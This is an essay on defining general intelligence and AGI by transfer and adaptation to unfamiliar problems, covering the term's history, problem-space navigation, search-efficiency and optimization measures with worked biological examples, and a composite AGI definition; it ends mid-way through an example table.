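# Defining general intelligence and AGI by transfer and adaptation to unfamiliar problems

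## What a definition of intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose competence carries over from one kind of problem to another, including problems its builders never prepared it for. The aim goes back to the 1950s, when artificial intelligence became a field. Some computer scientists now think it has been reached, and others think it makes no sense. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* reports no agreed test for whether a given system qualifies. Much of the disagreement comes from an older question about what people mean by intelligence and what the word "general" adds to it.

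In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine could evaluate 200 million positions a second. It could only play chess. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues (2011) observe in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that people would have had to reprogram it substantially to move its skill to any other domain. It would have needed new code even to play draughts, a simpler game on the same board.

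Deep Blue had enough speed and chess knowledge. It lacked the ability to learn from its own games, so people had to do that for it. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, one of its builders, says that grandmasters chose its opening moves and played practice games against it to expose its weaknesses. The team then worked out what each weakness was and whether they could fix it. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, they roughly doubled its speed and added features to its chess chip so that it could recognise more patterns. Campbell attributes the later win to improvements the team made "based on our experience".

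### Some vocabulary

A *task* is a piece of work with some test of success, such as making an omelette that a guest will eat. *Skill* is how well a system performs a given task at a given time. A cook who makes good omelettes this year may make poor ones after a decade without practice.

A *problem space* is the set of states a system could be in, together with the moves between them, the limits on those moves and a ranking of the states. For someone making dinner, the states are all the possible conditions of the food, the pans and the clock. Chopping and heating are moves. One limit is that a fried egg can't be made raw again, and the ranking runs from a ruined meal to a good one. Dinner is harder to describe this way than chess, which is unusually easy because its rules, moves and goals are all explicit and both players see the whole board.

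*Transfer* is the effect of what was learned in one set of conditions on performance or learning speed in another. It is near when the conditions are similar, as when someone who can make an omelette quickly learns to scramble eggs. It is far when they share little on the surface, as when a cook who has learned to start the slowest dish first may plan a house move in the same way. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that earlier learning makes performance or learning worse. An old electric plate stays hot for minutes after it is turned down, so a cook used to gas, where the heat drops at once, may burn a sauce that a nervous beginner would have watched.

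*Feedback* is information about the results of a system's own actions that it can use to act better. For example, a cook tastes the soup and then adds more salt. Deep Blue's practice games produced a lot of information about its faults, but this was not feedback for Deep Blue because only its team could use it.

*Priors* are the knowledge and biases a system has before it starts a task, whether they come from evolution, design or training. For example, a cook who has never seen a particular root vegetable still expects it to soften in boiling water. Deep Blue's opening library was also a prior, since people had selected it from centuries of chess study and loaded it before the first move.

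*Unfamiliar conditions* are those that neither past experience nor priors cover well, such as a stranger's kitchen where every label is in an unknown script. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees and depends on the system. Deep Blue often reached positions that nobody had played before, but its search and scoring rules already covered them. A small change in the rules of chess would have been far more unfamiliar to it than any of those positions.

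### Where the word "general" came from

Psychologists studied intelligence before AI researchers did. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a factor called *g*, for general intelligence, to represent a person's overall intellectual level. The evidence for it is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A year later Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced a scale for French schoolchildren with norms for each age. The German psychologist William Stern proposed the intelligence quotient, or IQ, in 1912, and Lewis Terman popularised it in 1916 with his American version of the Binet-Simon scale. IQ was originally mental age divided by actual age. An eight-year-old who performs like a typical ten-year-old has a quotient of 10/8, or 1.25, which testers usually multiply by 100.

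Adams and colleagues recount the doubts that followed. One person's level can vary a good deal between domains, and two people with the same overall level can have quite different strengths. Howard Gardner even proposed eight separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal intelligence. The dispute matters less here than the fact that *g* summarises differences among people who take the same tests. It cannot explain what a chess computer is missing, because it does not describe how a mind acquires new abilities.

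The founders of AI aimed to build something comparable with the whole human mind, but their large projects fell short. Researchers then retreated to practical problems and single functions. Wang (2019) writes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that topics such as "thinking machine" were close to taboo for a long time. Those who still pursued the original goal needed a new name for it, and Wang points out that each candidate implied a different criticism of ordinary AI. "Human-level AI" implied that existing systems were below the human level, "strong AI" that they were weak, and "artificial general intelligence" that they were special-purpose.

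Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel expected the title to cause trouble, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two objections to "strong AI": the philosopher John Searle had already given the phrase another meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insulting label for a strong chess player like Deep Blue. He also liked that the new term echoed the *g* factor. Goertzel recalls that the book came out in 2005. According to IBM, it came out in 2007, and Goertzel contrasted AGI with "narrow AI".

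Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. The term spread separately, among researchers who thought their field had narrowed. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, names Deep Blue as the kind of project they were reacting to. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated colleagues doing meaningful work from everyone else. She adds that some of the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

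### Four choices

People first used "general" to describe what Deep Blue was not, which leaves open what a general system would be. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and found strong similarities among them. The differences are easier to see if we treat the definitions as answers to four questions.

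**Doing or learning?** In the collection, Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", while the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defines it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Deep Blue did very well by Minsky's definition but had almost none of the capacity Woodrow described. Counting only what a system does is a problem because the list of impressive tasks keeps changing. Chess looked like a good test in the 1950s because clever people were good at it. The historian Thomas Haigh told Live Science for *What Is Intelligence?* that by the 1970s, it was clear that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. Chess therefore stopped being a test of it two decades before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue.

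Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, counts a machine as intelligent only when it works out for itself how to solve a problem, not when people have told it how. Xu accepts the odd consequence that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent while it trains and stops being so once training ends. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, asks for task success to play a slightly larger role, since that is closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. It would be strange, for example, to call a surgeon unintelligent while she is only applying what she knows.

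**Over which problems?** Xu notes that researchers use "general" in two senses. Some mean that a system can solve a wide range of problems, others that it can solve problems its developers did not fix in advance. Breadth alone does not prove that a system can learn, because programmers could in principle work through a long list of problems one at a time. Legg and Hutter, however, regard learning as implicit in their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. I think both views can be right, depending on the list. Preparation can replace learning if the list is finite and known, but no one can prepare for every problem on an open-ended list.

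A system can be general without being competent at everything. Goertzel conceded from the start that every real system will be better at some problems than at others, but held that some systems are still more general than others. *Generality* in this sense is how evenly a system's competence, or its ability to acquire competence, extends over different kinds of problem. *Universality* is competence at every possible problem, which is a much stronger property.

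A definition of intelligence has to settle what a system is compared with. The obvious choice is a human, a standard that Bennett (2025) calls intuitive but anthropocentric and hard to quantify. It is also unclear which human to use. Adams and colleagues wrote that the celebrated systems of their day lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, yet one of their examples, Deep Blue, had beaten the best chess player alive. Such a machine has no clear place on a single scale that puts humans at one point. One could instead compare a system with its own past performance, with blind trial and error, or with the best result that any system could achieve. Wang draws an analogy with flight, where "to fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both sensible engineering goals, but anyone who confuses them will reject good aircraft.

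**How much data, time and human help can the system use?** With unlimited resources, a program could solve problems by trying every possibility, but most people would hesitate to call it intelligent. Several definitions therefore take resource use into account. Ray Kurzweil's, in Legg and Hutter's collection, is about making the best use of limited resources, including time. Whether AGI must learn from as few examples as people need is still disputed, according to IEEE.

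The human help a system needs to adapt is the easiest requirement to overlook. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have needed significant reprogramming and hand-scored data before it could work in a hospital or a call centre. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. Xu distinguishes general *algorithms* from general *systems*. Developers can apply a general algorithm to many problems by building a new solver for each, whereas a general system needs no changes to its source code once it is running. IBM says Deep Blue's architecture was later used in financial modelling and drug research. If so, the method was general as an algorithm, and engineers adapted it to each field.

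In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but argues that people still adapt them to new ones by choosing prompts, training settings and documents to retrieve. He estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such choices, and sometimes several hundred. The estimate is rough and counts trivial defaults the same as crucial design decisions, but it shows how much human work can contribute to a score that appears to belong to the machine alone.

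### What makes one definition better than another

None of these choices has a provably correct answer, but some definitions are still better than others. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it for some purpose. A dictionary definition of AI would be whatever AI researchers have been doing, which may help a journal editor but is useless to someone deciding what to build.

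Wang judges working definitions by four requirements borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who drew them up in 1950 while trying to define "probability". The first is similarity to ordinary usage. A definition of intelligence has to apply to normal human beings, must not rule out animals and machines by fiat, and should not count every sorting program as intelligent. The second is exactness. The definition should draw a line without relying on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking", and, since intelligence comes in degrees, give some guidance on how to measure them. The third is fruitfulness, which means the definition should tell a builder which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to leave out. The fourth is simplicity, which Carnap also ranked last. A General Theory of Intelligence's *Working Definition* reproduces the passage in which he asks for a concept only as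 simple as the other three requirements allow.

The requirements conflict. The psychologist Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition is short and as exact as the tests, but it doesn't cover a crow or a chess computer, for which nobody designed the tests, and it gives an engineer no guidance beyond building a machine that passes the tests. Chen (2026), who applies the same four criteria to six definitions, including IQ testing, likewise finds existing definitions too centred on humans to compare people and machines fairly.

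Wang admits that how much weight each requirement deserves is subjective. His own definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, emphasises learning and resource use. The weighting has practical consequences because a definition sets a research goal, and progress towards one goal need not be progress towards another. In a mostly friendly reply, Thórisson (2020) takes up Wang's warning that adopting a definition before anyone has a good scientific understanding of the phenomenon can misdirect research.

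## Intelligence as finding a way to a goal in an unfamiliar problem space

Wang defines intelligence by adaptation. An older idea is easier to test, because the test is to block a system's usual route to its goal and see whether it finds another. The psychologist William James (1918) illustrated this idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it forever. Romeo heads just as directly for Juliet, but if a wall is in the way, he climbs it or finds another route. Unlike the filings, he can change his path as often as he needs to while keeping the same goal.

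James thought the marks of a mind were pursuing ends and choosing the means to them. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, credit him with a shorter version: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." Reflexes and practiced habits, such as walking or playing the piano, reach the same ends as deliberate acts without deliberation. He thought psychology should include them, even if that left its boundary vague.

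This leaves open how anyone finds the second route, and how much harder some routes are to find than others. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied people solving puzzles and wrote programs to do the same, supplied the missing structure with their idea of a problem space, whose moves they called *operators*. Anderson (1993) illustrates it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 27 possible arrangements and the shortest solution takes 7 moves. With ten, there are 59,049 arrangements and the solution takes at least 1,023 moves.

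Anderson points out that "state" can mean either the actual disks on their pegs or the solver's internal coding of them, and Newell and Simon usually meant the coding. So two people with the same puzzle may be searching different spaces. Someone who has learned to treat the top three disks as one unit has far fewer states to consider than a beginner.

Problem spaces grow so fast with the size of the problem that trying every possibility soon becomes impossible. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) starts from Newell and Simon's remark that intelligence has to avert "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". In this tradition, *navigation* means choosing moves through a problem space to reach better-ranked states, including by a new route when the usual one is blocked.

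### The dog and the fence

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, illustrates navigation with a dog that wants food on the other side of a fence. Suppose the food is a metre away and the nearest gap in the fence is ten metres along. Every position the dog can reach in a few steps is farther from the food, so a dog that accepts only moves that bring it closer will stay where it is. To reach the food, it first has to move about ten metres away from it.

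The spot by the fence is a *local maximum*, a state better than all its neighbours but worse than some state further off. Levin proposes that a system's intelligence in a given space is roughly proportional to its ability to use memory and prediction to avoid getting stuck at local maxima. The size of the detour it will tolerate then roughly measures its patience or foresight.

A dog that has lived in the garden for years will trot to the gap out of habit, so the fence tests its ability to find a way only if the garden is unfamiliar. Even in an unfamiliar garden, a dog wandering at random would eventually come across the gap. Reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much searching it took.

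### Cells and tissues

For Fields and Levin, a problem space is any collection of states with some notion of distance between them, so it need not consist of places. The possible patterns of gene activity in a cell form one such space, and the possible shapes of a body form another. Fields and Levin define intelligence as competency in navigating any such space, and argue that living things were doing this long before there were brains or muscles.

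Their best example is the kidney tubule of the newt, a tiny pipe whose wall is normally formed by several cells joining up. When experimenters make the cells larger, fewer join up and the pipe still comes out the right size. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends round on itself, leaving a hole of the normal diameter. The two methods use different molecular machinery, since the first depends on signals between cells and the second on bending one cell's internal skeleton. This closely fits the phrase about fixed goals and variable means.

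Tadpoles give a different kind of evidence. To become a frog, a tadpole has to move its eyes, jaws and other parts of its face. When experimenters scramble these parts, most of the tadpoles still become largely normal frogs. If each part moved a set distance in a set direction, the frogs' faces would be scrambled too. Instead, the parts travel along new paths, and sometimes overshoot and come back, which is hard to explain without some feedback about where they are.

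Levin accepts that even a thermostat corrects errors, and calls simple circuits of that kind the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. His test for crediting a system with goals is whether doing so helps people predict and control it better than a purely mechanical description would. By that test, nobody should say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains everything the flask does. Whether a system counts as having goals under this test depends partly on the observer, who also chooses the problem space and how to rank its states.

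### Putting a number on the search

Chis-Ciure and Levin formalize this by defining a problem space as P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩, where S is the set of states, O the operators, C the constraints (forbidden combinations of state and operator), E an evaluation that scores each state, and H the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the system takes into account. Newell and Simon had concentrated on S and O. Chis-Ciure and Levin specify all five for two organisms, the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which crawls towards a chemical signal, and the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow its head.

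| Part | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|
| States | which of about 500 patches of the cell surface is active | where the cell types are, and the voltage along the body |
| Operators | pushing out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds | stem-cell division, migration and specialisation |
| Constraints | tension and limited area of the membrane | head-to-tail signals, and channels between cells |
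| Evaluation | energy spent on moving | difference from the normal body shape |
| Horizon | 1 step of 0.3 seconds | about 22,000 steps of 1 second |

The horizon is the least well supported entry. For the amoeba it is the time the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell, and for the flatworm a six-hour stage that stem cells go through before dividing. Chis-Ciure and Levin call such figures educated guesses. A six-hour stage before division is not evidence that the tissue looks six hours ahead, the way a dog must look past its first few steps along the fence.

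The measure of intelligence itself, *search efficiency*, needs only two numbers:

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

Both costs are averages over many attempts, in whatever unit suits the case, such as seconds or energy. The blind searcher picks at random among the permitted moves. For a fair comparison, it must face the same space, constraints and cost per move as the agent. An agent that does only as well as chance has a K of 0. If the blind searcher's cost is ten times the agent's, K is 1, and if it is a hundred times the agent's, K is 2. One unit of K equals about 3.3 bits. K is negative when the agent does worse than chance. For example, the dog that never leaves the fence never reaches the food, so its search cost has no limit, and a dog wandering at random would do better.

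In the Tower of Hanoi, K can be calculated without estimates. A player making random legal moves needs an average of about 142 to get three disks from one peg to a particular other peg. An expert needs 7, so the expert's K is log₁₀(142/7), or about 1.3. With ten disks, the figures are about 14.6 million and 1,023, which makes K about 4.2. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task, because blind search and the agent's search both take more moves in a larger space. But in this puzzle the random player's moves increase much faster than the expert's, so K rises with the number of disks even though the expert is no cleverer and uses the same short method.

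### The amoeba

In the worked example, a *Dictyostelium* cell about 10 micrometres long has to travel 100 micrometres to reach food. Cells that wander without a signal spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a blind search time of 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the time for a cell following the chemical signal at 100 seconds. This is 150 to 200 times faster than a blind search, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

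They note that another common version of the diffusion formula halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. Their figure of 100 seconds for the agent to cover 100 micrometres looks less secure. It implies a speed of one micrometre per second, but in the same paper the cell pushes out 3-micrometre bulges every 15 seconds. If it advances by about one bulge at a time, the trip takes 500 seconds and K drops to about 1.5. Another error makes K too low. The formula estimates how long a random walker takes to get 100 micrometres from its start in any direction, and finding one particular patch of food would take longer.

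None of this changes the main result, that the cell does tens or hundreds of times better than chance. But the result is modest. The calculation uses distance and time, and leaves out most of the five-part description (the 500 patches, the energy budget, the horizon). The amoeba's landscape is also easy. No fence blocks the way, and the signal gets stronger all the way to the food, so a cell that always moves towards the stronger signal will arrive.

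### The flatworm

The flatworm case looks much more like a real problem. Barium blocks the potassium channels that nerve cells depend on. In experiments that Emmons-Bell and colleagues published in 2019, about 83% of worms in a barium solution lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37, still in barium, the worms had complete new heads that tolerated it. Flatworms don't meet barium in the wild, so they are unlikely to have evolved a specific response to it. Fields and Levin add that the cells don't turn over fast enough for the worm to try random changes and regrow its head from the cells that survive.

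The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 genes, or 1.98% of the 138,026 sequences in the reference set. To estimate how long blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A worm fragment has about 100,000 stem cells, and each divides about every 30 hours. If every stem cell tried a new combination at each division, trying them all would take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds. Blind search would therefore take about 2 × 10²¹ times as long, so K is about 21.

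This calculation assumes that exactly one of the 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations works, which is rarely the case in biology. If only some of the ten genes matter and changing the others does no harm, then every combination that includes the essential genes works, and a blind search finds one much sooner. The table changes only the number of essential genes and keeps the paper's other figures.

| Essential genes | Combinations that work | Time for blind search | K |
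|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 59 billion years | 12 |
| 5 | 1 in 4.7 × 10¹² | 160,000 years | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 27 million | 11 months | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 81,000 | about 30 hours | below 0 |

K reaches zero when about one combination in three million works. If working combinations are more common than that, the imaginary blind searcher would be faster than the worm. However, this comparison is biased against the worm because its 37 days include the time it took to build a head.

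There is little evidence to show which row is closest to the truth. Blocking one type of channel, TRPM, removes the tolerance, so at least one of the changes seems to be essential. The 2,700 differences come from finished heads, and many of them may be results of the adaptation rather than causes of it. Fields and Levin, describing the same experiment, refer to a difference in "only a handful of transcripts", which would suggest one of the lower rows.

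Other assumptions raise K. A truly blind searcher would not know which 2,700 genes to choose from, and if it had to pick its ten from all 138,026, K would be about 38. Having to get the direction and size of each change right would raise K further. The number ten is also an assumption. If the single working combination had five genes, K would be about 9, and if it had twenty, K would be about 44. Chis-Ciure and Levin present 21 as a minimum, but that holds only if solutions are as rare as they assume. They warn that K is only as good as its blind baseline, and the flatworm example supports this. The worm clearly did better than blind search, but how much better is unknown, and the estimate could be off by twenty orders of magnitude in either direction.

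### Who pays for evolution's search?

Even a reliable K would not show whether the worm or evolution deserves credit for finding the solution. Levin suggests that the worm's cells may treat barium as a familiar kind of problem. Their ancestors would have met other conditions that overexcite nerve cells, and evolution may have equipped them with a general response to such conditions. If so, the cells recognised the kind of problem and tried a remedy that natural selection had found through an enormous search over hundreds of millions of years. The worm itself never searched 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations, or any large number.

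K leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the worm's response. One could add that search to the agent's side of the ratio, but then hardly any animal would beat chance on a single problem, and a human engineer, who also inherited a brain, would do no better than the worm. One could instead spread it over every occasion on which any descendant used the response, but that makes it negligible again. Neither seems right for all purposes. The source of the worm's competence doesn't matter for predicting whether it will survive in barium, but predicting how it will cope with something its ancestors never met in any form requires separating priors from learning.

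Timing how long the worms take to adapt a second time could help show whether their response is inherited. Adapted worms lose their tolerance after 30 days in fresh water, and a second dose of barium then destroys their heads within a day. If they regrew tolerant heads faster than the first time, they would have kept something from the experience. If they took another 37 days, an inherited response would look more likely.

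### Counting rare outcomes instead

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a different measure in *Optimization* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divides by the total. The result is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal is the system's *optimization power* in bits, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. His example is a Toyota Corolla, since very few arrangements of its atoms would make a vehicle at all, let alone one as good.

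Optimization power measures how small the target is, while K measures how efficiently the system reaches it. If only one combination in 5.6 × 10²⁷ works for the flatworm, finding it counts as about 92 bits of optimization power, whether the worm takes 37 days or 37 years. K would fall by 1 if the worm took ten times as long.

Two commenters on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, illustrated the problem. One compared a landscape that has one hill with a landscape of the same size that has many. The highest point is equally rare in both, so reaching it earns the same number of bits, but a climber who only goes uphill will reach it in the first and probably get stuck in the second. The dog's fence poses the same difficulty. The other commenter imagined two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. In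 the second, they must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Only two outputs satisfy the first task, so it scores far more bits, even though a program for it is easy to write.

Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the pattern, and would be the harder one for a searcher that could only submit guesses and be told "right" or "wrong". This is a fair defence of optimization power as a measure of rarity, but it also shows why optimization power alone shouldn't be used to measure intelligence. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky himself proposed dividing the bits by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient optimization". By this measure he rated evolution as stupid by human standards, because it uses so much time and material on each design. Dividing by resources brings his view close to K, and raises the same question of which resources to count.

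Both measures also have trouble with James's iron filings. The filings score well on optimization power because a clump of filings on a magnet is a very rare arrangement, and on K because they reach the magnet much faster than specks drifting at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) avoids this by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Filings go to the magnet by default, so they score zero. K can give the same result if we treat magnetism as a constraint that the blind searcher also has to obey. But then we have to decide which parts of an amoeba's inherited chemistry are constraints and which are the amoeba's own doing.

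An obstacle makes the two cases easier to tell apart. Chis-Ciure and Levin include "unforeseen obstacles" in their verbal definition of intelligence, but they estimate K for the amoeba on an open path. Yudkowsky gives a related test in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He says it makes sense to call something an optimizer when people can disturb it so much that they can no longer predict its next steps but can still predict where it will end up. For example, someone playing Deep Blue could be fairly sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

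### Is it cognition at all?

Some philosophers reject extending intelligence to cells and tissues, and Chis-Ciure and Levin answer two of them at length. One, Fred Adams, objects that words such as "memory" and "decision" change their meaning when biologists apply them to cells. He holds that real cognition needs representations that are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong. For example, a person can want to meet a famous author without wanting to meet the woman next door, even if they are the same woman, and it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for an amoeba.

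The reply relies on another flatworm experiment. Researchers briefly exposed worms to a drug that altered the pattern of voltages across their bodies. The worms still looked normal and had one head. But when the researchers cut them, the pieces grew two heads, and did so again when cut later. The voltage pattern therefore stored something about a future body that differed from the present one, and what it stored could be wrong by the standard of a normal worm.

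This answers part of the objection, since the pattern does seem to be about something and to allow for error. But a thermostat set to 22 degrees in a cold room also stores a state that differs from the present one, and the experiment gives little sign of anything like the author and the neighbour. Chis-Ciure and Levin concede that a high K is not cognition in Adams's sense and say that their main claim concerns intelligence, so someone could accept every K in their paper and still agree with Adams's definition of cognition.

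Carrie Figdor's objection is more damaging to the numbers. She argues that biologists identify a function partly by its evolutionary history and the physical parts that carry it out. Saying that a dog and a piece of flatworm are both "solving problems" ignores their differences in both respects, and she calls this a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that K ties the claim to measurable quantities such as division times, speeds and energy, and requires researchers to state their assumptions.

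Openness makes it possible to recalculate the flatworm figure, but it doesn't make K comparable between species. The amoeba's 2.2 comes from distances on a surface and the worm's 21 from combinations of genes, and the gap between them mostly reflects the sizes of the two spaces. The paper acknowledges this problem for brains, where one could describe the same small piece of cortex by its connection strengths, firing rates or individual spikes, and each choice would shift K. Comparisons are safer within one space, for example between two strains of amoeba on the same gradient.

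A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that experiments on learning by association in single-celled organisms have clear limits and that some do not replicate well. Chis-Ciure and Levin agree that claims of such learning are difficult to test. This doubt doesn't affect either value of K, because an organism can search efficiently without learning.

### High scores for specialists

That last point makes it hard to use K to define general intelligence. A few lines of code will solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks. With twenty disks, the program's K is about 8, far above the amoeba's, but the program can't do anything else. Deep Blue was a similar specialist, vastly better than chance at finding good chess moves.

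Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, at the end of *Measuring Optimization Power*, is "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives but not dams, and beavers, which do the reverse. The post has no formula for the cross-domain part. Adding up a system's scores in different spaces would not be enough, because a box containing a chess program and a Tower of Hanoi program would score on both games and still be unable to play a third.

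The scores don't measure whether what a system learns in one problem space makes its search in the next more efficient. One could test this by taking flatworms that have adapted to barium and flatworms that have never been exposed to it, then exposing both groups to a new poison that works in a different way. If the barium-adapted worms recover sooner, they have transferred something from the first problem to the second. Their K for barium would be the same whether or not this happened.

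## Generality as transfer, and the definition of AGI built on it

Comparing barium-adapted flatworms with fresh ones would show whether solving one problem had helped them with another. The same idea, applied to machines and to many kinds of problem, gives a definition of AGI:

*A system is an AGI to the degree that, placed in unfamiliar conditions across many domains, it uses feedback to reach better outcomes without people rebuilding it for the task.*

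This definition combines clauses from different authors. The clause on unfamiliar conditions comes from Wang, who defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and from Xu, who uses "general" to mean solving problems that developers did not fix in advance. The clause on many domains comes from Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments". The idea of reaching better outcomes comes from work on navigation by Newell, Simon and Levin.

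*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists learning from the consequences of actions, which the feedback clause covers, among the kinds of learning an AGI should be capable of. It also lists learning by watching others, which the composite definition leaves out. A robot that learned to fold shirts by watching a person would need little feedback of its own, and it would be odd to count this against the robot.

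The last clause follows Kriuk, who says that any system bridging narrow and general AI must adapt to a new task without a person redesigning, retuning or rebuilding it. The words "to the degree that" echo his definition of *adaptive* intelligence, which a system has "to the extent that" it needs no settings chosen by people. Kriuk offers neither statement as a definition of AGI. He also expects a general system to form its own goals, which the composite definition does not require.

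Two recent works come close to stating the whole composite definition. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes AGI as a highly adaptive system that autonomously acquires a very wide range of knowledge and skills. It adds a stronger demand, that the system can improve its own cognitive ability. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph about machines with bodies by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closest. Its "Physical AGI" must act effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and acquire more competence when its knowledge falls short, "without being redesigned for each task". The monograph also sets a level of performance, comparable to that of capable humans, which the composite definition does not.

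In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) consider AGI a problematic concept but find that researchers' definitions repeatedly emphasise adaptation, learning, transfer and open environments. Company definitions mostly refer to human performance or economic value instead.

### Act, observe, revise, act better

*Physical AI* gives the example of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen that pulls on a drawer and cannot open it. The drawer may be latched or jammed, or the robot may have a poor grip. All three produce the same observation, so pulling harder is a bad next step. The robot could learn more from a small, careful push. If the drawer shifts slightly and then stops abruptly, a latch becomes more likely, so the robot revises its plan, feels for a catch and pulls again.

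The revision can happen in several places. The robot might change its plan, write a note to itself or update the numerical weights of its neural network. The Shanghai team accepts any of these mechanisms, provided that experience leads to more effective behaviour. The team separates three outcomes:

- *Direct transfer*: the robot opens the drawer with what it already knows, perhaps after a lot of planning.
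- *Episodic adaptation*: it works out the latch but keeps nothing from the experience.
- *Persistent capability expansion*: it can open latched drawers from then on, and has not lost its other skills or its ability to learn.

Evidence for persistent expansion is the hardest to get. π0.5, a robot-control model, has handled household objects in homes that were not in its training data, but this shows only that its competence was broad. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes programs for new skills and stores them in a library without changing its underlying language model. The team does not count even Voyager as a fully autonomous lifelong learner, and says that a claim of persistent expansion would need evidence over a longer period. Dohare and colleagues also found in 2024 that standard deep-learning methods can gradually lose the ability to learn when they have to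 keep learning new things.

A fair test has to hold several things fixed. *Physical AI* lists the performance standard, the computing resources, the number of interactions, the human assistance and the safety constraints. If any of these changes during the test, a higher score may only reflect extra computing time or help. Evaluators should also report prior training separately, because the system may have already trained on a task that they consider new.

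Testing the effect of feedback requires a separate control, because a robot that makes fifty random attempts will probably succeed at some of them even if it learns nothing. Comparing it with a second copy that gets the same number of attempts but never sees the results would show how much of the improvement comes from feedback.

### Two invented systems

Suppose system X scores 90 out of 100 on tasks its builders prepared it for, and system Y scores 60. Both score 10 when they first try new tasks from several other domains. After fifty attempts with feedback, X scores 12 and Y scores 70.

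X is the better choice for someone who only needs the familiar tasks done. By the composite definition, Y is far closer to AGI, because it gained 60 points with practice and X gained 2. An average over familiar and new tasks puts X ahead by 50 to 35 before any practice, and Y ahead by 65 to 51 afterward.

Gains can also be misleading. Imagine a third system, Z, that scores 85 on the new tasks at its first attempt and 86 after fifty. Its gain is even smaller than X's, but it outperforms both X and Y throughout. Under a literal reading of the definition, Z is rated too low because it hardly needs feedback. The sensible fix is to measure how well a system does within a fixed number of attempts, including the first. This agrees with the Shanghai team's view that new learning is necessary only when existing competence is no longer enough.

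Y's 60 points also don't prove transfer, since Y might have improved just as quickly without its earlier training. To find out, we need a copy of Y that never trained on the familiar tasks. Suppose the two learn as follows:

| Attempts on the new tasks | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
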